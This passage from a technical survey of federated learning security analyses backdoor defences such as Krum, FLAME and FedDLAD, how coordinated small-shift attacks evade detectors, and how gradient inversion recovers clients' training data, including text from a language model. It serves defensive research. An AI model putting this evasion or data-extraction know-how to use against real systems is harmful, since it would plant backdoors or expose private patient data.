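4. It pardons the untrusted clients whose adjusted updates are most similar to this reference, up to a fixed number, provided that their cosine with it is positive. It then combines their updates with the reference, in proportion to the number of clients in each part.

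The experiments had 50 clients, usually with 20% malicious, and sampled half of them per round. On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data (α = 0.5), FedDLAD reduced attack success from 85% under plain averaging to 2.5%, while accuracy fell from 78% to 75%. FLAME and Multi-Metrics both left attack success at about 78%. Tests with parts of FedDLAD removed produced the following attack success rates on heterogeneous data:

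| Parts used | Clothing images | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted and untrusted groups only | 96.3% | 85.6% | 50.0% |
| With sign reversal | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| With sign reversal and pardons | 3.5% | 0.5% | 4.7% |

Grouping clients stopped the backdoor almost completely when the clients had similar data, but failed when their data differed. Reversing signs provided most of the protection on heterogeneous data. Pardons raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, which suggests that the first step had excluded useful honest updates.

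Reversing the sign of an outlying value is a drastic correction that can move a parameter in the wrong direction. Suppose five clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 for one parameter. With a multiplier of 1.5, the quartile rule changes 2.0 to −2.0, and the average goes from 0.56 to −0.24, although the other four clients average 0.2. If the client that sent 2.0 was honest but had rare data, the server has moved the parameter away from the value that data supports. Even so, setting outlying values to zero or to the median worked much worse in the experiments, leaving attack success above 40% on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the rule. Such an attacker could send a large value with the wrong sign and let the server reverse it, provided that the client ends up in the trusted group or is pardoned.

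### Choosing a response

A flag can justify a mild response without justifying a severe one. If p is the probability that a flagged client is malicious, acting on the flag is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}},$$

where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of acting against an honest client and $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of not acting against a malicious one. If missing an attacker costs 20 times as much as losing one honest update, the server should exclude a client for the round when p is above 5%. If wrongly banning a hospital costs five times as much as missing an attacker, a ban requires p above 83%. A detector whose flags are half false is good enough for the first decision but not for the second.

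False flags also harm clients. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damage to reputation, lost payments and exclusion from later projects among the consequences, and warns that these can discourage participation.

**Excluding a client for one round** limits a mistake to one update, but clients with rare data can be excluded every round. SD-CSFL also withholds the next shared model from flagged clients. An honest client then keeps training an outdated model, which could make its updates look even more unusual. Alharbi and colleagues also tested sending flagged clients a slightly noisy copy, which keeps them in training and avoids revealing that the server has flagged them. This made accuracy fluctuate more and sometimes raised attack success slightly.

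**Banning a client** should require repeated flags. With a 10% false positive rate and independent errors, 88% of honest clients would get at least one flag in 20 rounds. Only about seven in a million would get ten or more, while an attacker whom the detector catches 90% of the time almost certainly would. But errors are often not independent, and a ten-flag rule would almost certainly ban the five honest clients that FedMAST kept rejecting. The rule would also do little against an attacker who can return under a new identity.

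**Down-weighting** reduces the harm from both kinds of error. Halving a flagged client's weight keeps half of its contribution, whether that is honest or a backdoor, and an attacker can cancel the reduction by doubling the length of its update. The server therefore needs to clip updates as well. Clipping alone doesn't require flagging any client, but it leaves the direction of a malicious update unchanged.

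**Investigating further** makes the most sense when there are few clients and the operator knows who they are. A hospital can check whether a flag came from an attack, a faulty scanner or an unusual group of patients, but an operator usually cannot ask a phone's owner about a flag. Iglewicz and Hoaglin advise using strict rules to discard data and much looser ones to choose what to investigate. They also recommend recording every outlier and its cause, if known. In a federated system, this record would let the operator estimate how many flags are false and adjust the threshold.

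## Malicious updates that stay within normal variation

A threshold can separate malicious clients from honest ones only if their scores differ. Attackers who know how honest updates vary can keep every value they send within that variation and still change the shared model, because they all shift it in the same direction while the honest clients' deviations largely cancel out.

### How far attackers can move a median

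In an example with 100 clients, the server takes the median of the values they send for one parameter. The 80 honest clients send values from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the other 20 clients are malicious. If all 20 malicious values are above the median, the 50 values below it are all honest. Those 50 are 62.5% of the honest values, and 62.5% of a normal distribution lies below μ + 0.32σ, so the attackers have moved the median up by 0.32 standard deviations.

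In general, let e = f/n be the malicious share, and let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The honest values below the median must make up half of all values, so

$$(1-e)\,\Phi(z) = \tfrac12, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-e)}\right).$$

Malicious clients cannot push the median above this point, whatever values they send, because more than half of all the values are honest ones at or below it.

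| Malicious share | Largest shift, in standard deviations | Honest values beyond the shifted median |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 47% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 44% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 38% |
| 30% | 0.57 | 29% |
| 40% | 0.97 | 17% |

*Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (Adrover and Ruiz, 2025) gives the same formula for the median's maximum bias, the largest error that a share e of bad values can cause in a very large sample. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) proves that this bias is close to 1.25e when e is small. Adrover and Ruiz credit Peter Huber with showing in 1964 that the median has the smallest maximum bias among estimators that move with the data when every value shifts by the same amount. Replacing the median with a trimmed mean therefore cannot reduce the maximum bias.

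The malicious values only have to lie just beyond the shifted median, where 30 of the 80 honest values also lie. *Higher order asymptotics for the MSE of the sample median* (2010) similarly proves that, in large samples with a small share of bad values, bad values only slightly to one side of the centre are enough to produce the median's worst error. A rule that flags values three standard deviations from the mean, or even one, would flag none of these attackers.

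### A million small shifts

Now suppose that the model has a million parameters, that honest values vary independently in each, and that the attackers shift every one by 0.32σ. The distance between the shifted median and the honest mean is

$$0.32\,\sigma \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 320\,\sigma.$$

An honest update typically differs from the mean by about σ in each parameter, so its total distance from the mean across all parameters is about 1,000σ. Nearly all honest updates lie between 998σ and 1,002σ from the mean. A malicious update at the shifted point is only about a third as far away, so a detector that flags distant updates would pass it even if its reference were the exact honest mean. Using the median as the reference makes detection harder still, because the malicious updates coincide with the median while the honest ones are about 1,050σ from it.

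This error is consistent with theory. The squared shift is 0.10 of the honest variance, and when a fifth of the clients are malicious, no rule can have a robustness coefficient below 0.33.

The average of 80 honest clients also misses the true mean, by about 1,000σ/√80 ≈ 112σ in each round. This error is random, so over 100 rounds it grows only tenfold, to about 1,100σ. If the attackers push in the same direction every round and σ stays constant, their shift grows a hundredfold, to 32,000σ.

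These malicious updates are too central and too similar to each other. FoolsGold penalises clients that resemble each other, and AlignIns rejects updates that agree with the majority too closely. Attackers who imitated natural scatter would lose most of their influence. If their values varied around the shifted point as widely as honest values vary around the mean, the median would move by only 0.06σ. A detector should therefore also test for updates that are suspiciously close to the reference or to each other, although such tests limit only the patterns they measure.

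### How real updates depart from the calculation

When 20% of clients are malicious, the median always moves to the 62.5th percentile of the honest values, but the distance of that percentile from the mean depends on the distribution. Under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal, it is only 0.20 standard deviations from the mean. If honest clients fall into two equal groups, one sending −1 and the other 1, the attackers can move the median from 0 to 1, a full standard deviation. Heterogeneous data can therefore let attackers move the median much further than the normal calculation suggests.

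Real parameters are also correlated, because they belong to the same network. Neither this correlation nor differences in standard deviation between parameters change the ratio of 320 to 1,000, if the second figure is a root-mean-square distance. But correlation makes the distances of honest updates vary more, so an unusually central update is less conspicuous. A detector that accounted for the correlations could flag a change that no honest client would make, but it would have to estimate them from a few dozen updates, and the covariance matrix of a million parameters has about 500 billion distinct entries.

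The calculation also assumes that attackers coordinate and know the mean and standard deviations of honest clients' updates. They can estimate both from their own clients' updates if their data resemble everyone else's, but very different data would make the estimates poor.

Being able to shift the model within the limits of normal variation doesn't guarantee that attackers can plant a working backdoor. They can choose separately whether to raise or lower each parameter, but a backdoor requires particular changes, and one that needs a large change in a few parameters may not fit within those limits.

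### Judging all parameters together

Most of the 320σ comes from handling parameters one at a time. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) note in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that the error of the coordinate-wise median can grow in proportion to e√d. The error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, can grow at the same rate.

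Tukey's median avoids this growth. It is the point chosen so that even the most uneven flat cut through it leaves as many data points as possible on the smaller side. Adrover and Ruiz give its maximum bias as 0.67σ when 20% of the data is bad, and this is the total distance across all parameters, however many there are. But the estimator breaks down when a third of the data is bad, and computing it exactly is infeasible in high dimensions.

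No method can remove the error entirely. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that if two possible means of the honest values are close enough, an attacker can add values that make the data the same in both cases. If the honest values are normally distributed and 20% of clients are malicious, this works for means up to 0.64σ apart. A rule given the same data in both cases must miss one of the means by at least 0.32σ. This matches the earlier figure of 0.32, but applies to the whole update instead of each parameter.

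Efficient algorithms get close to this limit if they have on the order of d/e² samples. For a million parameters and 20% attackers, that means 25 million clients, ignoring constant factors. Federated learning has far more parameters than clients. Anderson and Phillips (2025) tested estimation methods in that situation in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. After they adjusted a threshold for the small sample, several methods had roughly the same error as the average of the honest points alone.

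Their best method, quantum entropy scoring, looks for directions in which many points deviate together, so it can expose a group whose members each look normal. In the example with 100 clients, the variance along the direction that 20 identical attackers share is 0.2 × 0.8 × 320² ≈ 16,000σ². A single honest update contributes about 1,000²/100 = 10,000σ² along its own direction, so the group stands out. With 10 attackers, the variance is only about 1,800σ², and the group no longer stands out from the honest updates.

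Anderson and Phillips got these results mainly on normally distributed data with a known covariance, and found that the methods performed worse when the honest data were far from normal. They also tested the methods on the internal representations of language and image models, but not on client updates.

### Small changes against the early defences

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small coordinated changes to many parameters could get past every defence they tested. Until then, researchers working on attacks and defences had assumed that an attacker had to send updates far from the honest ones. In the paper's experiments, the clients had identically distributed data, which is the easiest case for a detector, and the attackers saw only the data of the clients they controlled.

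Their tests included Bulyan, then the leading defence. It runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates, then averages the values closest to the median in that set for each parameter. The model reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. The table shows how much accuracy the model lost when attackers tried to ruin it, and how often a backdoor with a pixel-pattern trigger worked in a separate test.

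| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy, 20% malicious | Backdoor success, 24% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 81% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84% |
| Krum | 66% | 95% |

Plain averaging did best in both tests. If a fifth of the clients send values 0.32σ from the mean, the average moves by only 0.06σ, because the honest clients dilute them. The median can move by the full 0.32σ, and Krum can use a malicious update undiluted. Even with 5% malicious clients, Krum lost a third of its accuracy. The server still can't rely on plain averaging, because a single huge update would defeat it. A stronger version of the attack also achieved 100% backdoor success against averaging on handwritten digits.

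Bulyan's selection step can make its second step more vulnerable. With 12 attackers among 51 clients, it selects 27 updates, which could include all 12 malicious ones. That would raise the malicious share from 24% to 44%, and the largest possible shift of a plain median from 0.40σ to 1.28σ.

The backdoors lowered accuracy by four to eight points on CIFAR-10 under the three robust rules, and by about one point on digits. Baruch and colleagues argue that a server training for a new task would not find such a loss suspicious, because it would not know what accuracy to expect. Their networks were small and their baseline accuracy of 59.6% was low, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. Their formula also overstates the undetectable range. For 20 attackers among 100 clients, it gives about 0.50σ instead of 0.32σ, because it divides by the number of all clients instead of only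 the honest ones.

### A small error in the wrong direction

Proofs for robust rules usually limit the distance between the combined update and the honest average. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that such a limit does not guarantee progress. Training reduces the loss only if the combined gradient g̃ points broadly the same way as the true gradient g, that is, if

$$\langle g, \tilde g\rangle \ge 0.$$

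If the true gradient has length 1 and the rule guarantees an error of at most 2, the combined gradient can be the exact reverse of the true one and still satisfy the guarantee.

In one of their examples, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send values below −0.1. The median of the five values is −0.1, so the parameter moves the wrong way by an amount that an honest client also sent. Krum fails in another example, where six honest clients send values between 0 and 0.5 and three attackers send −0.1. The attackers' values are identical and close to the lowest honest values, so Krum chooses −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.22.

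Such reversals get easier as training goes on. The honest mean approaches zero near a minimum, but the differences between clients remain because each still trains on its own random batches. Xie and colleagues prove that when honest clients outnumber attackers by one, the attackers can reverse the expected median once the honest mean in every parameter is smaller than

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-f-1}}.$$

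For 13 honest clients and 12 attackers, this limit is 0.29σ. The median calculation shows that a smaller group of attackers can also do harm: if 20% of clients are malicious, they can reverse any parameter whose honest mean is less than 0.32σ from zero.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, the median failed with 12 attackers and Krum failed with 11. That is almost half of the clients, far more than most operators would expect. The median failed against large values on the wrong side, whereas Krum resisted large reversed updates but failed against small ones. Krum had passed its original test against reversed gradients only because the attackers in that test sent very large ones.

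### An attacker who sees every honest update

In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025, later revised), Fenaux, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the most information possible. It knew the defence and its parameters, and saw all the honest updates before sending its own. They split CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 20 clients, all of which took part in every round, and counted a backdoor as successful if it worked on more than half of triggered images.

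| Defence | Malicious clients that defeated it | What it leaves unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | The direction of an update within the length limit |
| Krum | 1 | The content of an update that is close to its neighbours |
| Median of means | 2 | A slight shift in the same direction across all parameters |
| FLAME | 2 | Changes that stay inside the main cluster and the length limit |
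| Multi-Metrics | 4 | Changes that leave its three measures at typical values |

The first version of the paper reports tests with one, two, four and eight malicious clients, so these figures are not exact minimums. Median of means divides the clients into random groups, averages each group's updates and takes the median of those averages for each parameter.

Krum selected the single attacker's update in every round, and the backdoor's success rate reached 97%. Accuracy was higher than when Krum trained on honest clients alone, so an operator watching it would have seen an improvement. Krum normally passes on a single client's update, but the attacker's contained much of the honest clients' average.

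When eight clients were malicious, clipping did not stop the backdoor at any limit. A tighter limit delayed the backdoor but reduced accuracy by up to 20%. Sun and colleagues had found that clipping stopped an attacker who knew the limit, but they tested only one attacker among 30 clients.

Krum usually looked strong against attacks that were not designed to evade it. In the same paper, ordinary patch and blended-image backdoors, a distributed trigger and Neurotoxin all had success rates below 5%. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports that Krum cut a backdoor's success rate about fifteenfold in a system with four clients, and to exactly zero in two of five runs. Results like these show how Krum handles attackers who do not adapt to it, but an operator cannot assume that all attackers will be like that.

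The tests on Krum describe a worst case because they let the attacker see everyone else's updates, which a real client would rarely be able to do. The attacks on clipping and median of means required only knowledge of the defence. Attackers with data like everyone else's can also use their own updates to approximate the honest ones, as the attackers in Baruch and colleagues' work did.

Fenaux and colleagues also made reasoned predictions about newer defences, including AlignIns, MARS, MASA and BART-FL, without testing them. In the first version of their paper, they conjectured that MESAS, a detector that combines many measures, would fail too because its design resembles Krum's, but they had no code to test. AlignIns has two-sided tests that Krum lacks, so Krum's failure does not show whether AlignIns would fail.

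### The theory behind Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux and colleagues argue that detection and removal fail on different attacks, so each can stop attacks the other misses. Detection catches updates that are far from the honest ones. Removal uses fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further on clean data, to erase backdoors that made only small changes.

They describe an attack by a single number δ, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Their first proposition is that detection works better as δ grows, so there is some distance $\delta_1$ above which it stops every backdoor. Their second is that fine-tuning works better as δ shrinks, so there is a distance $\delta_2$ below which it removes every backdoor. An attacker then has to stay in the gap

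$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1.$$

If detection catches every attack above 3 and fine-tuning erases every attack below 2, attacks between 2 and 3 survive. One conjecture is that a suitable pair of defences can close this gap, so that no backdoor survives both.

The first proposition is plausible for Krum but false for some of the other defences the paper puts in the same category. Clipping and medians only limit an update's influence, so the attacker keeps whatever influence the limit allows, however distant the update is. The paper's own attack on median of means works by sending oversized updates. Cosine tests ignore scaling, so a larger δ need not help them detect an attack either. Even under Krum, model replacement, which the paper classes as a large-update attack, achieved 100% success in the first version's tests, although accuracy also collapsed to between 10% and 34%, which any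 operator would have noticed.

The second proposition is incomplete because δ measures only one round. Small deviations in the same direction add up over hundreds of rounds, so a small δ does not guarantee a small change in the finished model. Even a small change does not guarantee a weak backdoor, because some parameters matter more than others. Fine-tuning on clean images does not directly correct the backdoor, since those images do not contain the trigger. It can remove the backdoor only by incidentally changing parameters that the backdoor depends on.

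Even if both propositions hold, they do not show that the gap can close. Closing it requires $\delta_2$ to be at least as large as $\delta_1$, and the propositions do not relate the two. The operator can lower $\delta_1$ with a stricter detector, which rejects more honest clients, or raise $\delta_2$ with harsher fine-tuning, which damages the model. These changes always close the gap if taken far enough. As Fenaux and colleagues note, replacing the model with random numbers would remove any backdoor. The conjecture is therefore useful only if it limits how much accuracy the operator may lose.

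Heterogeneous data also widen the gap, because a detector that tolerates more varied honest updates has a higher $\delta_1$, while fine-tuning gets no stronger.

The tests depend on a third proposition, that the attack best at beating the detector is also the best attack against the detector and fine-tuning combined. The reasoning is that this attack makes the largest change the detector allows, and larger changes are harder to erase. But two changes of equal size can differ in how well they survive fine-tuning, so an attacker might do better with a smaller change to parameters that clean training hardly affects.

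The first version partly tests this possibility with Forget-Me-Not, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning on a single machine. With eight malicious clients and no detector, fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate from 95.5% to 35.7%. This suggests that the removal stage can resist an attack built against fine-tuning in general. It does not show what would happen if an attacker designed one update to both pass the detector and survive this particular form of fine-tuning.

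### What the combined defence achieved

The removal stage builds on super-fine-tuning, a method that repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate while the model trains on clean data. The high rates are meant to remove the backdoor, and the low ones to restore accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 models, super-fine-tuning destroyed accuracy without removing the backdoor until Fenaux and colleagues limited the length of each gradient, a variant they call clipped super-fine-tuning.

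In the revised tests, three detectors paired with clipped fine-tuning held attack success to between 14% and 36% with eight malicious clients out of 20. The first version shows how much depended on the partner. With 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data, a patch trigger had these success rates after fine-tuning:

| First stage | 1 malicious client | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 94% | 92% | 99% |
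| Krum | 12% | 11% | 19% | 36% |
| Norm clipping | 17% | 40% | 68% | 84% |
| Median of means | 5% | 85% | 97% | 91% |
| Repeated median of means | 4% | 94% | 99% | 100% |

Krum with clipped fine-tuning also kept the attack's success rate between 5% and 9% when the trigger was blended into the whole image. Clipped fine-tuning paired with either clipping or median of means failed once there were enough attackers. The first proposition does not apply to these two rules, which may explain the failures.

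The gap may narrow without closing, and the evidence that it closes is weaker than a count of successful defences suggests. That count treats any attack success rate below 50% as a win for the defence, but a trigger that works on 36% of images is still a usable backdoor. The model's ordinary mistakes can't explain all of that 36%, because attacks that failed to plant a backdoor under Krum scored only 1.5% to 4.2%. The patch trigger's success rate also tripled when the number of attackers rose from one to eight.

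Fenaux and colleagues report that fine-tuning with 2,000 images changed the accuracy of the Krum models by between −4.1 and +7.1 points. This range excludes the accuracy lost by using Krum itself. The final Krum models had 70% to 76% accuracy, 7 to 12 points below models trained by plain averaging under attack. Fine-tuning after norm clipping gave about 84%, but this combination failed to stop the backdoor when four or more clients were malicious.

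With only 500 clean images, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more but also lowered accuracy more. Krum followed by fine-tuning held the backdoor's success rate to between 7% and 26%, but accuracy fell by a further 10 to 18 points, to between 57% and 64%. Norm clipping failed in two of eight settings, and each version of median of means failed in one. In the worst case, fine-tuning after median of means cut accuracy from 85% to 33%, although the single attacker had failed to plant a backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a model overfits a small clean set and overwrites what it learned before, including the backdoor, in which case some of the protection comes from damaging the model.

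A separate test combined Krum with fine-tuning on 100 to 5,000 clean images. The backdoor's average success rate was below 50% at every size, though it reached 68% in one run with 100 images. Accuracy rose by 25 points between 100 and 500 images, and by 2 points between 2,000 and 5,000. An operator can't measure the success rate of an unknown trigger, but can stop fine-tuning when accuracy on the clean set levels off. In these tests, the backdoor's success rate had also levelled off by then.

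The results were similar when the clients had heterogeneous data. The attack reached at least 97% success against Krum alone and stayed below 50% after fine-tuning, with final accuracies between 73% and 74%. On handwritten digits, fine-tuning cut success to between 9% and 24% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. However, a model trained only on the server's 2,400 clean digits reached 94.7% accuracy, and the worst of the defended models reached 97.4%, so federated training added less than three points in that case.

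The clean data in all these tests came from the same collection as the clients' data. FLTrust needs only about 100 clean examples as a reference, while the removal stage worked well here with about 2,000. Fine-tuning on an unrepresentative set could erase what the model had learned from clients with unusual data.

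## Data leakage that client updates do not reveal

A server can learn about clients' data without poisoning anything, because honest updates contain information about the training examples used to compute them.

### How an update exposes its training data

In a fully connected layer, each neuron j multiplies the input x by a vector of weights and adds a bias, $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$. If a client trains on a single example, the gradients for that neuron are

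$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = c_j\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = c_j,$$

where ℓ is the loss and $c_j = \partial \ell / \partial z_j$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x. If this is the model's first layer, x is the client's raw data.

Suppose a record is (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and $c_j$ is −0.4. The weight gradient is (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) and the bias gradient is −0.4, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns the record exactly. The server does not need $c_j$ or the client's step size, because both cancel in the division.

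With a batch of several examples, the gradients add up and the division returns a mixture,

$$r_j = \sum_i \lambda_{ij}\,x_i, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{kj}}.$$

The coefficients add up to one, so this is an affine combination, as Bouros and Liavas (2026) point out in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*. Some coefficients can be negative. If the batch consists of (0.2, 0.9) with $c = 0.3$ and (0.8, 0.1) with $c = -0.1$, dividing each $c$ by their sum gives coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5. The result is (−0.1, 1.3), which resembles neither input.

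Larger batches do not always hide the examples, though. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero when $z_j$ is negative. An example that leaves a neuron inactive contributes nothing to that neuron's gradients, so a neuron that only one example activates exposes that example. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses such neurons to recover the rest of the batch.

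1. The server computes $r_j$ for every neuron.
2. It runs each result through its own copy of the model, trying every possible label, and checks whether the bias gradients match those it received. A mixture of examples fails this check.
3. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed examples from the update.
4. Some neurons now have only one unknown example left, so the server repeats the process until it finds nothing new.

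Taking several local steps does not protect a client that has only one example, x. Under plain gradient descent, the weight changes add up to x times a number and the bias changes add up to that same number, so dividing the first sum by the second still gives x. Several steps help when they use more examples. They also hide the intermediate models from the server, which needs them to calculate what each example contributed to the update.

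Image models often start with a convolutional layer, where the division doesn't return the image. The server can instead guess an image, compute the gradient that it would produce, and adjust the guess until this matches the gradient it received. A common version minimises

$$1 - \cos\big(g(x),\,g^{*}\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x),$$

where $g^{*}$ is the client's gradient, g(x) is the gradient for the guess, and TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours natural-looking images.

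### Reconstruction, membership and properties

Gradient inversion is a form of reconstruction, which recovers the training examples. In membership inference, the adversary already has a record and wants to know whether a client trained on it. If the clients are training on heart failure patients, the answer can reveal a diagnosis. Property inference estimates a fact about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of a hospital's patients who smoke.

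A model that resists reconstruction of its training data can still reveal whether a particular example was in that data, because models usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu et al., 2026) studied attacks that track this and similar signals over many rounds. Other clients can attempt these attacks too, since they receive the shared model in every round.

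### Why no detector can find a passive observer

Let M be all the messages that a participant sends during training. A detector uses M, and perhaps the messages of others, to decide whether to flag the participant. A passive observer follows the protocol and analyses copies of what it received on its own machine. Since the analysis does not change M,

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{it analyses the data}) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{it does not}).$$

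A detector's recall on passive observers therefore equals its false positive rate, whatever reference, statistic or threshold it uses. Suppose two of ten otherwise similar clients are passive observers and the detector flags 10% of honest clients. It also flags 10% of the passive observers, so on average they receive 20% of its flags, the same share as if it had picked clients at random.

The same argument applies to a curious server and to neighbours who exchange models without a server. It no longer applies if the observer changes what it sends, for example to extract more data. The argument also covers only evidence from messages, so an audit of the server's computers could still find stored updates or reconstruction software. Apart from such audits, the operator has to limit how much an observer could learn, which requires estimating how much the updates expose.

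### What a passive server can recover

Estimates of leakage risk can affect whether a project goes ahead. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that gradient inversion could expose patient data through the model weights, and the providers did not extend the project.

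Valadi and colleagues tested gradient matching on image models under conditions that favoured the server. The client trained on one image for a single step, and the server had the image's label. Among five modern classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, only Swin-T leaked an image with recognisable structure. ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T leaked traces of overall colour, and the reconstructions from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 were almost entirely noise. With two images in the batch, the reconstruction from Swin-T also became noise.

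Small design choices made a large difference to how much leaked. In training mode, batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using the mean and variance of the client's own batch, which complicates the relationship between image and gradient. In inference mode, it uses a fixed mean and variance. Three object detectors resisted the attack in training mode, but one of them, YOLOv8-nano, leaked a faint image in inference mode. An older classifier, ResNet-18, leaked recognisable structure from batches of 16 small images when normalisation came before each convolution, but not when it came after.

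Valadi and colleagues checked whether the attacks had failed only because the optimiser got stuck. They moved step by step from random noise to the true image and, at each step, compared the improvement in the gradient match with that from random steps of the same length. For the three object detectors in training mode, at least one of ten random steps beat the step towards the true image 88% to 97% of the time, so the gradient match gave the attack almost no guidance towards that image. This test needs much less computation than a full attack, but it did not work at ImageNet resolution, where random steps improved the match too little to rival the step towards the true image, even for models that resisted the attack.

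The results do not show that all image models are safe. Each setting used one target image, and Valadi and colleagues chose the ImageNet target for its vulnerability on Swin-T. They excluded attacks that use a second model trained on similar images, although such attacks can be considerably stronger. They also warn that common medical imaging systems, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the configurations that leaked.

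Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found much more leakage with their subtraction method. A passive server exactly recovered 94% to 100% of the images, with their correct labels, from ImageNet batches of up to 128. It also recovered a complete batch of 64 tabular records. But their network had only two layers, started with a fully connected layer of 1,000 neurons, and had random weights, as in the first round of training. The client also sent the gradient from a single step.

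These findings are compatible because the networks and attacks differ. Valadi and colleagues left out methods that calculate the inputs directly, partly because such methods typically require the server to modify the model, which the subtraction method does not. The subtraction method is a particular concern for tabular data, such as the records in the Swedish pilot, because neural networks for this data often start with a fully connected layer.

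Text can leak from large modern models as well. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) attacks Gemma 3 4B, a language model with four billion parameters. The gradient of an attention layer's weights is a product of two matrices, one of which contains the layer's inputs. If there are few enough tokens, the server can use this gradient to compute the subspace in which those inputs lie. It then searches, one position at a time, for tokens whose internal representations fit the subspaces of several layers. The attack reached a word-overlap score of 99% for one sequence and 92% for a batch of eight. These sequences were only 16 tokens long, and the client sent an exact gradient from one step.

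### When the server alters the model

A malicious server can send clients a model modified so that their updates expose more of their data. In one type of attack, every neuron in a layer measures the same feature, such as an image's average brightness, but with a different threshold. If only one image in the batch has a brightness between two neighbouring thresholds, subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's isolates that image. In a typical image classifier, the layer is deep in the network, so the server recovers an internal representation and needs another model to turn it back into a picture.

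Other attacks use training to find the malicious weights. SEER trains the shared model together with a secret decoder that picks out one image from a batch, such as the darkest. Geminio lets the server describe the target images in words, then changes the model so that matching images dominate the gradient.

Unlike a passive observer, a malicious server has to send clients something unusual. In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) argue that these attacks cannot be both effective and well hidden in realistic systems. Clients know the model's architecture, and their software normally rejects or ignores added layers. SEER relies on batch normalisation, which helps the server single out the darkest image by making each image's gradient depend on the rest of the batch, but many modern networks use other kinds of normalisation. Training for several local steps also overwrites the malicious weights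 before the client sends its update.

Wang and Li also propose a check that clients can run before normal training. The client takes five training steps on 128 of its own examples. After each step, it records the mean, standard deviation and largest absolute value of the weights and biases in the layers that attacks usually target. It records the same statistics for the outputs of up to three batch normalisation layers. The client flags the model if any of these statistics is too many standard deviations from its earlier average. The check took less than a second on a desktop graphics card.

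The evidence for this detector is limited. The main evaluation compares one attack with one honest training run and gives no detection or false alarm rates. Under attack, the score for the last layer's biases reached almost 100 billion, while scores in the honest run stayed below 4,000. But the score for the spread of the same layer's weights was only about 2,200, within the honest range. An older metric also detected this attack easily, so the comparison is little evidence that the detector would catch subtler attacks such as SEER.

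Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) ran a more extensive test in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, using four recent attacks, including SEER and Geminio. The clients in their test make three checks.

- **Weights.** The client looks for neurons that are nearly identical or multiples of one another, weights that take only a few values, and biases that are sorted or evenly spaced.
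- **Loss.** It compares the new model's loss on each local example with that of the model it last trained. It raises an alarm if at least two of four measures of unusually high or variable loss exceed their limits.
- **Gradients.** It compares the lengths of the gradients for each example under the two models. SEER makes these lengths much smaller and more uniform.

In simulated systems of 10 and 100 clients with heterogeneous data (α = 0.3), the checks detected the manipulated models in every configuration. False alarm rates were below 1% in most configurations, but reached 34% and 24% in two of the ten-client systems. Looser thresholds reduced these two rates to about 4% and kept detection close to 100%.

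If the server attacks a client once in 200 rounds, even a 4% false-alarm rate gives the client about eight false alarms for each real one. After each false alarm, the client refuses to send an update and misses that round of training. Together the checks took about 12 seconds for ResNet-18 and 22 seconds for the larger ResNet-34 on a data-centre graphics card, and a phone would need longer.

The loss and gradient checks also need a trustworthy earlier model for comparison. A client joining for the first time has none, so it has to use a random or public model. A server might evade the checks by altering the model slightly in each round to avoid a sudden change, just as a malicious client can use gradual changes to evade a detector that relies on the client's history.

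Carletti and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the checks. Newer attacks may also be harder to spot. *ARES* (2026) describes one that keeps the architecture intact and works on large batches. One of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's active attacks mainly changes the first layer's biases and recovered 98% of batches of 300. Because it leaves the weights varied and the biases unevenly spaced, it would probably pass the weight check, though the loss check might still detect it.

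### Secure aggregation hides attackers too

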